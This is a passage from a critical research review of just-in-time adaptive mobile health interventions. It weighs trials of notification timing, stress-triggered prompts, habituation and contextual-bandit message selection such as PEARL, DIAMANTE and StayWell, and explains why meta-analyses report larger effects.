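These differences are worth testing in another trial, but they don't yet justify basing a message schedule on them. With six types of message and four characteristics of the person or moment, there were at least 24 interactions to test, so about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Four were significant, with p-values from 0.005 to 0.040. That is more than chance would usually produce, but we can't tell which of the four would replicate in new participants.

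### Does one hour work better than another?

*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) is the largest direct comparison of times of day. It covered 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial well-being app that employers offer to staff, over 89 days. The app picked one of six times between 8:30 in the morning and 8:30 in the evening, then had a 50% chance of sending a health message. The outcome was whether the user rated things like sleep, energy and eating in the app within 24 hours.

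A message made users 3.9% more likely to fill in their ratings (95% interval 1% to 8%). This is a relative increase, so if half of users would have filled in their ratings anyway, a message would raise the share to about 52%. Of the six times, 12:30 had the largest increase, at 8.8%. The increase was also larger at weekends (8.7%) than on weekdays (2.5%), though that difference could have been due to chance.

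At face value, the estimates imply that moving every message to 12:30 would more than double the effect of a message but raise the number of people filling in their ratings by only about 5%, because most of them would have done so without a message. Both figures are probably too high, since the highest of six noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value for that hour. Bidargaddi and colleagues treated the hour-by-hour analysis as exploratory and didn't test whether the hours differed. An office worker's lunch break is still a plausible good moment, but none of the later trials covered here has tested it on new participants.

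In the couples trial, when prompts sent just before a planned activity targeted a person's own activity, the sensors recorded 6.8 fewer minutes, though this estimate is compatible with no effect. Prompts sent before the Sunday planning session were associated with 16.6 more minutes. This is surprising, because a prompt just before an activity arrives when the person can act on it. Prompts may work better when people are deciding what to do that week than when they are about to do it, or the prompts before planning may simply have had better content. Höhener and colleagues wrote different prompts for each occasion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of the message.

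### Letting sensors pick the moment

Many designers of adaptive programs would rather predict receptivity than send messages at a fixed hour. Receptivity means whether a person is able and willing to notice a message and respond to it at that moment. Asking people to name good times doesn't seem to help much. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications* (Morrison, Hargood and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier research in which text messages sent at times people had named as good were hardly better received than messages sent at random times.

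Morrison and colleagues tested a phone-based alternative in Healthy Mind, a stress-management app. Every 20 minutes, the phone recorded its location, its movement and the time. A naive Bayes classifier predicted from the user's earlier responses whether she would respond to a notification at that moment, and the app sent one only if the classifier predicted she would. Another group got one notification a day at a random time, by default between five and eight in the evening, and a third group got one every three days.

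People viewed 30% of the sensor-timed notifications and 28% of the daily ones. They did what the notification suggested 25% of the time in the sensor group and 19% in the daily group, a difference of 0.23 SD with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.82. So the trial is compatible with a large benefit, a moderate harm, or no effect. Only 77 people contributed usable data, after a technical error spoiled the data from the first 85. The algorithm also had little data to learn from, since users in its group received about eight notifications each over two weeks.

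Response times are no clearer. Morrison and colleagues write that people in the sensor and daily groups responded sooner than those in the occasional group, who got a notification every three days. But the averages they report show the opposite: 252 minutes in the sensor group, 195 in the daily group and 67 in the occasional group. With so few people and such long delays, a few forgotten notifications could produce differences like these.

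The delays may explain why better timing had so little room to help. Notifications stay on the phone until someone deals with them, and most of the six users the team interviewed said they did this when it suited them, not necessarily when the notifications arrived. If people already choose their own moment, a reminder to use a breathing exercise sometime today will gain little from being perfectly timed, but a warning that someone is about to walk past their usual pub might gain a lot, because it is useless an hour later.

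Another, more basic problem with predicting responses is that the moments when people are most likely to respond aren't always the moments when a message changes their behaviour most. Imagine that 10% of users open an app at eight in the evening without a prompt and 18% with one, while at ten in the morning the figures are 1% and 12%. An algorithm that looks for the highest response rate will choose the evening, even though a prompt then adds only eight openings per hundred users, compared with eleven in the morning. Training the algorithm on the difference a prompt makes would avoid this, but it requires deliberately sending no prompt at some moments.

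### Prompts triggered by stress

Some programs offer help only when they detect signs that a person needs it. Physical signs of stress are the obvious ones to use, and in 2025 two groups published trials of programs that detect them.

Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, used a sensor to measure heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. It tends to drop under stress, but it also drops during physical exercise, so the team first spent a day learning how each person's variability changed with movement. The system then sent a prompt when variability had been clearly lower than movement would predict for at least 13 of the past 28 minutes, and it also sent prompts at random times. Every prompt led to a one-minute exercise. In a study of 60 people, the exercise was slow breathing.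 In a study of 50, it was either mindful breathing or focusing on an object.

Reported stress fell after the exercise by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.07 in the second. Neither study found a significant difference between triggered and random prompts, for stress or for brooding over problems, but this doesn't show that the two worked equally well. In the first study, only 20 of the 60 people received any triggered prompts. The drop in stress differed by 0.02 points between the two kinds of prompt, with a p-value of 0.82, which implies a margin of error of around 0.17 points. Triggered prompts could have worked more than twice as well as random ones, or not at all, without the study detecting the difference.

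Heart rate variability rose more after triggered prompts, by about 13% more over the next ten minutes in the first study. Some of that is expected, because an unusually low measurement tends to recover on its own. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues checked for this by finding moments that met the trigger conditions but produced no prompt, and variability rose less after those. The check helps, but it isn't randomized. The system sent no prompts for an hour after each triggered one, so some of the comparison moments came shortly after an exercise the person had already done. Randomly assigning either the exercise or nothing at each trigger would have settled this. It would also have shown whether reported stress fell because of the exercise or just because people paused and answered the same questions twice.

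The other trial shows how hard it can be to test timing at all. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) gave 38 smokers a chest strap and two wrist sensors meant to detect stress and smoking as they happened. The app would then randomly send a short mindfulness exercise, a motivational message or nothing. But the stress algorithm was too strict and the wrist sensors had the wrong orientation settings, so the app collected only six questionnaires after detecting stress and five after detecting smoking. The team dropped those moments and analysed the rest.

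That left a simple comparison of a message with no message, among the 16 people who wore the sensors and completed enough of the exercises. In the last week, their negative feelings averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a message and 2.07 without one. Craving didn't change. The small difference in negative feelings was the only significant result among 27 combinations of outcome and period, so it may well be due to chance.

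Another smoking trial, Sense2Stop, had the same kind of difficulty. It enrolled 75 smokers, but only 45 had enough sensor data for the analysis in *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*. A stress-triggered program can only help people when they are wearing the equipment and it detects their stress. Even if a well-timed prompt works twice as well as a random one, a program that misses most stressful moments may do less good than one that sends a message every afternoon.

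### Do people stop responding?

Habituation could erase a message's effect whatever its timing. The effect declined most clearly in HeartSteps, which sent about three suggestions a day. In myBPmyLife, which sent about one message a day, the salt messages also lost some of their effect on app use but still had some effect after six months.

The evidence elsewhere is weaker. In Drink Less, the relative effect fell by an estimated 0.7% a day, but the 95% interval runs from a daily fall of 2.5%, which would halve the effect over 30 days, to a daily rise of 1.2%, which would increase it by about 40%. Users who had received a notification the day before responded almost as strongly as those who hadn't. The effect of JOOL's messages did not change significantly over 12 weeks, but the app waited longer between messages to people who had stopped using it, up to 15 days for the least active. People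 may get used to three messages a day and not to one, but these programs also differed in their messages, users and outcomes, and none randomized people to different frequencies for long enough to find out.

A notification's absolute effect can also shrink while its relative effect stays the same. Suppose 6% of users open an app unprompted in the first week and 2% in the fourth, as people lose interest. If a notification multiplies both figures by 3.5, it produces 15 extra openings per hundred users in the first week and only 5 in the fourth. More than two-thirds of Drink Less users had stopped using the app by day 23, so something similar probably happened there.

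A declining response can also mean that people have learned what the intervention taught. One Healthy Mind user told the interviewer that she had learned the techniques and now used them without opening the app. Golbus and colleagues raise the possibility that participants had similarly learned which foods were low in salt. To distinguish learning from boredom, researchers would need to keep measuring the behaviour itself after people stop responding to the messages.

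The trial left out 62% of the 3,300 people who had JOOL installed because they had notifications switched off, so the 3.9% effect applies only to the rest. Averaged over everyone with the app, the effect would be much smaller, since people with notifications off wouldn't see a message at any hour.

### The trials side by side

The first seven rows below compare sending a message with sending none, except for the salt messages in myBPmyLife, which were compared with all other moments. The last two rows compare ways of choosing when to send a message. Effects on app use and health behaviour are measured on different scales, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a more effective program.

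| Trial | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Effect | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps (Klasnja and colleagues) | 37 adults, 42 days | Suggestion or none | Steps in next 30 minutes | +14% (35 steps) | Declined from +66% |
| myBPmyLife (Golbus and colleagues) | 287 adults, about 6 months | Activity message or none; salt message or none | Steps in next hour; app use in next hour | Ratio 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04); +95.5% | No significant change for steps; declined for app use |
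| Drink Less (Bell and colleagues) | 349 app users, 30 days | Notification or none | Opening the app in next hour | 3.5 times as likely | No significant change |
| Couples (Höhener and colleagues) | 38 couples, 55 days | Days with or without a prompt | Sensor-measured activity that day | +11.2 minutes (own activity targeted); +7.2 (partner's) | Not estimated |
| StayWell (Figueroa and colleagues) | 373 adults, 60 days | Each of six message types or none | Mood after 3 hours, from 1 to 9 | +0.05 at most | No significant change reported |
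| JOOL (Bidargaddi and colleagues) | 1,255 app users, 89 days | Message or none | Self-monitoring within 24 hours | +3.9% | No significant change |
| Smoking cessation (Vinci and colleagues) | 16 of 38 smokers, 2 weeks | Message or none | Negative feelings, from 1 to 5 | −0.09 in final week | Significant only in final week |
| Healthy Mind (Morrison and colleagues) | 77 app users, 2 weeks | Sensor-timed or daily notifications | Share of notifications acted on | 25% or 19% (difference not significant) | Not estimated |
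| Stress triggers (Schwerdtfeger and colleagues) | 60 and 50 adults, 3 days | Triggered or random prompts | Fall in reported stress | No significant difference | Not estimated |

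## Do adaptive programs beat random or fixed ones?

PEARL is the best test so far of whether choosing messages with an algorithm works better than choosing them at random. It had far more participants than the other trials covered here, and its random, fixed and adaptive groups got the same number of prompts.

### How PEARL's algorithm chose a prompt

A contextual bandit algorithm chose the adaptive group's prompts. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing twelve machines with unknown payouts has to spend some coins finding out which one pays best, and most of those coins go into worse machines. In a contextual bandit, the best option can also differ between people or days, so the algorithm has to estimate which option works best in which circumstances.

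PEARL's options were its twelve combinations of theme and time, with prompts going out at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the system went through the same steps every day:

1. At midnight, it collected the data on each user. Some of these stayed the same throughout, such as age, answers to 20 survey questions about barriers to exercise, and step counts from the month before the trial. Others covered the past week, such as average steps, whether steps were rising or falling, and which prompts the person had received.
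2. A model built from decision trees predicted the reward from each of the twelve options.
3. The system either sent the option with the highest prediction or drew one of the twelve at random.
4. The person's tracker counted her steps over the 24 hours after the prompt, which gave the actual reward.

The reward was the relative change in steps:

r = (y − y₀) / y₀

Here y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the prompt, and y₀ is the person's average before the trial for the same prompt time and kind of day (weekday or weekend). If a woman usually takes 5,000 steps on a weekday and takes 5,500 after a prompt, the reward is 0.10. Comparing each person with their own baseline keeps the algorithm from favouring a prompt just because active people happened to receive it.

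A single reward is very weak evidence, because most people's steps vary a lot from day to day whatever prompt they get. To deal with this, PEARL re-estimated its model once a week using data from everyone in the adaptive group, up to 200,000 days of it by the end. So a user's prompts depended heavily on how similar people had responded.

The random draws in step 3 keep the algorithm from permanently dropping a good prompt because of early bad luck. Suppose afternoon prompts about ability work best for retired people, but the first twenty retired people to get one had a week of rain. An algorithm that always sent the prompt with the best results so far would stop sending those prompts and never collect the data needed to correct the mistake. The drawback of random draws is that some people get a prompt with a lower predicted effect.

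It is unclear how often PEARL chose prompts at random. Lee and colleagues set a parameter, ε, to 0.7 or 0.8 and define it as the probability of a random prompt. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the model's recommendation. The second reading seems more likely, and it means that 20% to 30% of prompts were random. In that case, PEARL's gain over random prompts might have been about 25% to 43% larger if it had always followed the same recommendations. If the printed definition is right, most of the adaptive group's prompts were random, and the trial tested a very weak form of adaptation.

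### PEARL's results

The table shows average daily steps for the people in the main analysis.

| Group | People | Month before trial | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change by month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 1,813 | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 | +289 |
| Random | 1,902 | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 | +353 |
| Fixed | 2,003 | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 | +354 |
| Adaptive | 1,993 | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 | +490 |

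Every group walked more, including the one that got no prompts. Better weather may have contributed, since people joined between February and June, and deciding to join an exercise study may have too. Without the other groups, researchers would have attributed the adaptive group's entire 490-step increase to the algorithm.

At one month, the adaptive group had gained 218 more steps a day than the random group and 238 more than the fixed group, and both differences were statistically significant. The primary outcome was the change by the second month, when the adaptive group's lead over the no-prompt group was 210 steps and still significant. Its leads over the random and fixed groups had fallen to 147 and 135 steps and were no longer significant (p = 0.19 and 0.20 after correction for multiple comparisons).

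Those leads come from a regression, but subtracting the changes in the table gives a similar lead over random prompts of 137 steps a day (490 − 353), or 2.4% of the baseline. That is 0.09 of the standard deviation (SD) in step counts before the trial, or 0.07 of the larger SD in the second month. The regression's 95% interval for the lead over random prompts runs from −15 to 309 steps, or −0.01 to 0.21 of the baseline SD.

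By the same subtraction, random prompts added about 65 steps over no prompts. Choosing the prompt appears to have added about twice as many steps as sending a random one, but this ratio could easily be wrong because the uncertainty about each figure is larger than the figure itself.

The regression's interval may be too wide because it seems to treat each person's baseline and second month as if they came from two unrelated people. Its standard error for the comparison with random prompts is 82.8 steps, and a calculation that makes this assumption, using the published means and SDs, gives 82.6. The standard errors for the other second-month comparisons match just as closely. But people who walk a lot in one month usually walk a lot in the next, so much of the variation between people should cancel out. If the correlation between the two months was 0.6, the standard error would be about 54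 steps and the interval would run from about 40 to 250 steps, which excludes zero.

The uncertainty could also be larger because participants in the adaptive group weren't fully independent, since each person's steps influenced the prompts that others received. The non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that adaptation added nothing, and 137 steps remains the best estimate.

### Attrition and late registration

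Lee and colleagues randomized 13,463 people and analysed 7,711 (57%). About 1,500 people withdrew and another 1,500 had too little tracker data. Most of the rest seem to have failed the entry criteria when the team checked their records, for instance because they already averaged more than 8,000 steps a day. Excluding people for what they did during the trial can bias the comparison, unlike excluding them for earlier behaviour.

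The analysis included 58.6% of the adaptive group and 57.0% of the random group, a difference of about 53 people. Those 53 people would have had to improve by about 5,000 steps a day more than everyone else to produce the whole 137-step gain, so this gap is too small to explain the result. Attrition could still matter if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The comparison with the no-prompt group is less secure because only 54.9% of that group remained.

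The PEARL team registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov retrospectively, although Lee and colleagues refer in their preprint to an earlier public registration elsewhere. Late registration lets researchers choose whichever outcome turned out best as the main one. In PEARL that was the one-month result, but the team reported the weaker two-month result as primary, which makes it less likely that they chose the main outcome after seeing the data.

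The gain may have been fading, but the drop from 218 steps to 147 is well within the margin of error. In a separate analysis of daily data, the adaptive group's lead over the no-prompt group shrank by an estimated 0.6 steps a day, with an interval from a fall of 3.4 to a rise of 2.2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's reward could explain a fading gain, because it covered only the next 24 hours and so gave no extra credit to prompts that build a lasting habit.

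### Did the algorithm personalize, or just find better prompts?

An adaptive program can beat a random one without tailoring messages to individuals. If one kind of message works better for everybody, the algorithm will learn to send it more often, but a designer who already knew which kind worked better could send it to everyone without an algorithm.

PEARL's adaptive program probably worked partly by favoring prompts that did well on average. The adaptive group got 10% more prompts about ability than the random group and 7% more prompts in the afternoon. Ability prompts were the most popular, with 90% of ratings positive. PEARL had no group that got only the prompts that worked best on average, so the trial can't show how much of the 137 steps came from personalization.

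The model's most influential features also suggest that little of the gain came from responding to people's current state. The top three were step patterns before the trial, weight and age, all measured at the start. The most influential recent measurement was the previous day's step count. This ranking isn't proof, because a feature can help predict how much someone will walk without helping predict which prompt would suit them.

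In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the adaptive group rated the prompts' customization and relevance favourably, compared with 27% in the random group. Only about three in ten people in those groups answered, so the gap may not hold for everyone. A quarter of respondents in the random group thought their prompts were well customized, as did 11% in the group that received none, so people's sense that a message suits them is a poor measure of whether it was chosen for them.

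### Why the survey-based rule didn't help

PEARL's fixed rule sent people more prompts about the obstacles to exercise they had reported. By the second month, this had added an estimated 12 steps a day compared with random prompts, with an interval from about −150 to 170.

The rule may have failed partly because it changed people's prompts only modestly. It scored each barrier as 5 minus the person's survey answer, then sent themes in proportion to those scores. If someone rated planning 2 out of 5 and the other five themes 4, planning would score 3 and the others 1 each. Planning would then make up 38% of her prompts, compared with 17% in the random group, and most of her prompts would still be about things she had little trouble with. The rule's failure is therefore weak evidence against giving survey answers more influence over which prompts people receive.

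A barrier that someone reports may also be a bad topic for a message. The fixed rule sent many prompts about physical opportunity, meaning whether people's surroundings make exercise easy. Those prompts got the lowest ratings of any theme, and participants' comments suggested that the prompts often referred to pavements or stairs that weren't nearby. Someone with nowhere pleasant to walk would report that as a barrier, but a message telling her to use a nearby path won't remove it. The adaptive algorithm had the same survey answers but could also use data on how much people walked after each kind of prompt.

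### DIAMANTE's larger effect

In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger advantage in their study of DIAMANTE, a walking program for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. They analysed 168 people over 24 weeks. One group got only a weekly question about mood. The other two also got messages with feedback on their steps and messages encouraging them to walk, chosen at random for one group and by a contextual bandit for the other. The bandit used Thompson sampling, which picks each option in proportion to the estimated probability that it is the best one, so it tries everything at first and experiments less as data accumulate.

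By the end of the trial, daily steps had risen by an estimated 19% in the adaptive group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the group that received only the weekly question. Adaptation appears to have added almost 550 steps a day, four times the gain in PEARL.

However, the two groups didn't get the same number of messages. In both, "no message" was one of the options, and the bandit chose it much less often than the random draw did:

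| Share of days with | Random group | Adaptive group |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback message | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| No motivational message | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Average messages a day, both kinds | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The adaptive group got 18% more messages, or about 48 extra over the trial. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of choosing messages well with the effect of sending more of them.

But the extra messages are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The random group improved slightly less than the group that got neither kind of message, so there is no sign that a few dozen more messages of the same quality would have added hundreds of steps.

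A bigger problem is that the groups started at different activity levels. The adaptive group began at an estimated 3,197 steps a day and the random group at 3,698. By the end, they were at about 3,803 and 3,757, a difference of 46 steps. The difference at the start wasn't statistically significant, so it could have arisen by chance in groups this small. But if the adaptive group happened to begin during an unusually inactive few weeks, some of its increase would have happened anyway.

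The statistical model also let people differ in how much they walked but not in how quickly their walking changed. With about 55 people in each group, a few who took up regular exercise could account for much of a group's upward trend. The narrow interval around the adaptive group's daily increase, 2.45 to 4.78 steps, doesn't allow for that possibility. The trial is still some evidence for adaptation, and the increase was 31% among the 63 participants recruited from public clinics. But the trial is too small and unbalanced to show that the gain is several times what PEARL found.

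### StayWell's null result

StayWell, the 60-day program of supportive texts, avoided the problem of unequal message counts. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,121 adults. The random and adaptive groups each went without a supportive message on about eight of the 60 days, and a third group got only the daily request to rate their mood.

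Depression scores fell by 3.14 points in the adaptive group, 2.50 in the random group and 2.66 in the mood-rating group. The differences between groups weren't significant for depression (p = 0.23) or anxiety (p = 0.053).

The adaptive group improved more because it started out worse. Its average depression score fell from 11.52 to 8.38, while the random group's fell from 10.89 to 8.39. High scores tend to fall somewhat regardless of treatment, so comparing improvements overstates the adaptive program's advantage, and comparing final scores slightly understates it. A standard adjustment for baseline, based on the published averages and SDs, puts the advantage at about 0.4 points on a 24-point scale, or 0.06 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.17). The same calculation for anxiety gives 0.10 SD. Although the result was null, its best estimate is close to PEARL's.

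The algorithm had very little data because it fitted a separate model for each person, using only that person's mood ratings. Seven options (six kinds of message and none) at three times of day made 21 combinations to test in 60 days, or fewer than three days per combination. People in the adaptive group also left about a quarter of the mood requests unanswered. Figueroa and colleagues found that in the random group, no kind of message raised mood by more than about 0.05 points on a nine-point scale. Three noisy ratings are too few to detect differences that small. PEARL's model was less individual, but pooling gave it enough data to learn from.

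The supportive messages may also have been too weak for better selection to matter, since people who got none of them improved just as much. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may help. After finding no overall difference, they made four subgroup comparisons. In one of these, among people with milder depression, the adaptive group improved by 1.18 points more than the random group. Because the comparison was one of several made after the main result, the finding needs to be tested in a new trial.

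Software errors also caused problems. The team removed 97 people because a coding error had kept them from getting the algorithm's messages as intended. *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* describes an earlier StayWell trial in which a coding error caused the adaptive group to get random messages too. A trial of an adaptive program is informative only if someone checks which messages the program sent.

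### Randomizing between the algorithm and chance

A trial can also compare an algorithm with random choice within the same person. Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues (2026) did this with 49 people aged 14 to 25 in *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth*. At each of up to 210 decision points, their app randomly determined whether the algorithm or a lottery with equal odds would choose the next short exercise, such as one based on mindfulness or self-compassion. Participants got an exercise either way, so the difference in outcomes between the algorithm's choices and the lottery's directly measures the gain from adaptation.

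Every night, the app retrained a separate neural network for each participant on that person's earlier questionnaires and exercises. The network predicted the participant's answers to the next six questionnaires, about a day's worth, under each possible exercise. The app then averaged the predictions across 15 questions on topics such as mood, stress and energy, and was more likely to select exercises with better predicted results.

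After algorithm-chosen exercises, participants agreed slightly more with the statement that they could handle any difficulties they might encounter, by 0.147 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.044, based on the 42 people with usable data). Positive and negative feelings showed no benefit. This is weak evidence, because even with no real effect, at least one of the three outcomes would reach p < 0.05 about 14% of the time if they are independent.

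The app's selection method may have diluted the effect. It used a softmax function, which makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its predicted score. Suppose the model predicted that one of eight exercises would leave the person half a point better off than any of the others, a large difference for a short exercise. The app would pick that exercise only 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% under random selection. If the predicted differences were smaller, the two methods would have been almost the same. Rauschenberg and colleagues also point out that the algorithm may have picked exercises that work better for everyone instead of matching them to the person. The same could be said of PEARL.

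### Medication reminders without a random group

The REINFORCE trial compared adaptive texts only with no texts, so it can't show how much the adaptation itself added. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues describe the trial in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024). They gave 60 people with diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. Half also got daily texts from a learning algorithm, which varied features such as whether the message mentioned loved ones or reported how many days the person had taken their pills that week.

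Over six months, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the texts after adjusting for baseline characteristics (interval 1.7 to 27.1). The unadjusted averages, 74.3% and 67.7%, differ by 6.6 points, so the result depends considerably on the adjustment. A plain daily reminder might have produced most of either increase.

An exploratory analysis of the 29 people who got texts suggests that many of them had little to gain from personalized messages. It sorted them into three clusters by which kind of message went with the best adherence, and 16 fell into a cluster that adhered equally well with every kind. The sample is small, though, and those 16 may have had preferences that the trial couldn't detect.

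Before these trials, *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* (2014) used simulations to predict that a learning algorithm would raise adherence by 5 to 14 points over existing approaches such as simple reminders. REINFORCE's result doesn't confirm this prediction, because its comparison group received no messages. The simulations also assumed that a message helps only if it matches the patient's particular barrier, such as forgetfulness or worry about side effects. A reminder would then do nothing for someone worried about side effects, so better matching was bound to produce a large gain. *Refinement and Adaption of Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Behavioral Messaging* describes a planned trial that would compare adaptive messages with other messages, by sending the control group untailored texts up to once a day.

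### Adaptive goals in WalkIT

The WalkIT trial adapted people's daily step goals rather than the wording or timing of prompts. The static groups had a goal of 10,000 steps every day, while each person in the adaptive groups had a daily goal set at the 60th percentile of their last nine days' step counts. *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* (Hurley, Hollingshead and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone whose nine days, in order of size, were 1,000, 1,500, 2,600, 4,500, 5,000, 5,700, 6,300, 8,000 and 11,000 steps. That person's next goal is the sixth figure, 5,700. A goal set this way is above the person's typical day but within what they have recently managed, and it drops after a bad week.

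*Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) compared adaptive and static step goals in 96 inactive and overweight adults over 110 days. Static goals produced a larger initial increase in daily steps, 2,630 compared with 2,149, though the difference wasn't significant. But daily steps then fell by 18.3 each day with static goals and by 7.7 with adaptive ones. By day 110, the adaptive groups were walking an estimated 1,030 more steps a day than the static groups.

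About 340 of those steps reflect the adaptive groups' higher baseline. Compared with static goals, the change from baseline with adaptive goals was about 480 steps a day lower at the start of the trial and 690 higher at the end. Averaged over the 110 days, it was about 100 steps a day higher, but this estimate is very uncertain because the trial was small. A short study would have favoured static goals, so an evaluation of an adaptive program has to run long enough to show any difference in how long the effects last.

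In the early weeks, the timing of payment mattered more than the type of goal. People who earned a dollar each day they met their goal initially increased their steps by 746 more than people who were paid monthly for taking part. Payment isn't persuasion as defined here, but the comparison suggests that an immediate reward can do more than a well-chosen message.

### How large is the gain?

PEARL and StayWell should get the most weight because they were large and their random and adaptive groups received almost the same number of messages. The adaptive group's gain over the random group was 0.09 SD at two months in PEARL, and 0.06 SD for depression in StayWell after adjusting for baseline. Their precision-weighted average is 0.08 SD, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.15. Using StayWell's anxiety scores or PEARL's second-month SD instead gives an average between 0.06 and 0.10.

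Averaging effects on steps and depression scores is crude, and two trials are too few to show how much the gain varies between programs. The smaller trials suggest the effect could be larger in some settings, most promisingly among DIAMANTE's clinic patients, but none provides strong enough evidence to change the estimate much. For someone like PEARL's participants, 0.08 SD is about 120 steps a day, or a little over a minute of walking.

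This estimate covers choosing among prewritten messages and a few broad times of day. PEARL's algorithm could pick 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., and StayWell's could pick one of three windows, each three hours long. Neither could wait until someone had just sat down with nothing to do, so the estimate doesn't show how much a program could gain by picking the exact moment.

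## Why do some reviews report much larger effects?

A gain of 0.08 SD is hard to reconcile with the much larger effects in two reviews that pooled trials of adaptive health programs. *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)* (Wang and Miller, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. It found that, on average, just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) beat waiting lists by 1.65 SD and other treatments by 0.89 SD. For PEARL's participants, 0.89 SD would be about 1,300 extra steps a day, roughly ten times what PEARL's algorithm added over random prompts. *Using a complexity science approach* (Xu and Smit, 2023) found an average effect of 0.77 SD.

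Reviews of tailored health messages, the field's usual name for personalized ones, found much less. Noar and colleagues (2007), in *Does tailoring matter?*, pooled 57 studies of printed materials with 58,454 participants and found an average effect of r = 0.074. This is a correlation between getting the tailored version and changing one's behaviour. With two groups of equal size, it converts to SD units as follows:

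d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

That gives 0.15 SD. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) covered 88 programs. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) says that the large reviews of tailored messages generally report r = 0.06 to 0.10, or 0.12 to 0.20 SD. It found a larger effect for messages matched to people's motives.

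Even these smaller figures may not come from personalization alone, because later reviews disagree about what Krebs and colleagues compared tailored programs with. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* says the comparison groups got untailored material, and reports that 56% of women in the tailored programs kept up with mammograms, compared with 50% of the others. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* lists the same meta-analysis under inactive controls. If some comparison groups got nothing, the average includes the effect of getting any message at all.

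The review *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) also found a small average advantage over comparison groups, 0.15 SD (95% interval 0.05 to 0.26).

| Review | Comparison | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Miller | JITAI or waiting list | 1.65 |
| Wang and Miller | JITAI or another treatment | 0.89 |
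| Wang and Miller | Participants before and after | 0.79 |
| Xu and Smit | Participants before and after | 0.77 |
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues | Message matched to motives or generic message | 0.35 |
| von Lützow and colleagues | Program or a mix of comparison groups | 0.15 |
| Noar and colleagues | Tailored print or a mix of comparison groups | 0.15 |

### Improvement that would have happened anyway

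Xu and Smit's figure of 0.77 SD is the easiest to explain, because the studies they pooled measured people before and after a program, so it includes everything else that changed in the meantime. People often join a health program when they are doing unusually badly, and many would have improved without it. Suppose a study recruits people whose depression scores average 1 SD above the population mean, and scores a month apart correlate at 0.7. Without treatment, they will average about 0.7 SD above the mean a month later, an improvement of 0.3 SD.

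Some before-and-after analyses divide by the SD of people's changes instead of the SD of their scores, which can inflate the effect size further. If the before and after scores correlate at 0.875, the SD of the changes is half the SD of the scores, so the same improvement looks twice as large.

The size of a reported effect can depend heavily on what the program groups are compared with. In their review, von Lützow and colleagues report an effect of 0.15 SD at the end of the programs, relative to comparison groups. They also report an effect of 0.65 SD one to six months later, but this figure compares people in the program groups with themselves at baseline. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that the benefit grew after people stopped using the apps, and it is weak evidence that the programs have lasting effects.

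Physical activity studies have the same problem. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, including BariFit, the program for people who had had weight-loss surgery. BariFit's users increased their walking by 1,866 steps a day, but its individual walking suggestions had no significant immediate effect. People tend to walk more as they recover from surgery and lose weight, so the increase is weak evidence that the app worked. In another trial, 68 inactive older adults each received one of three apps. Exercise rose by 189 minutes a week across all three groups, with no significant difference between the apps. The trial had no group without an app, so it can't show how much of the increase any of the apps caused.

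Xu and Smit describe their result as robust to bias. Bias checks in a meta-analysis mostly test for differences between studies, such as larger effects in smaller studies, so they can miss a problem that every study shares.

### What the comparison group got

Wang and Miller's effect of 1.65 SD comes from nine comparisons with waiting lists. People on a waiting list get no help, and some may put off changing because they expect help soon. The figure also fits poorly with the same review's finding that participants in adaptive programs improved by an average of 0.79 SD from their own baseline. If the groups started out equal, the people on waiting lists would have had to get worse by 0.86 SD to produce a gap of 1.65 SD. The two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so they needn't match exactly, but the mismatch is large. Wang and Miller report that their effects persisted in sensitivity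 tests, which makes it less likely that a single unusual study is responsible.

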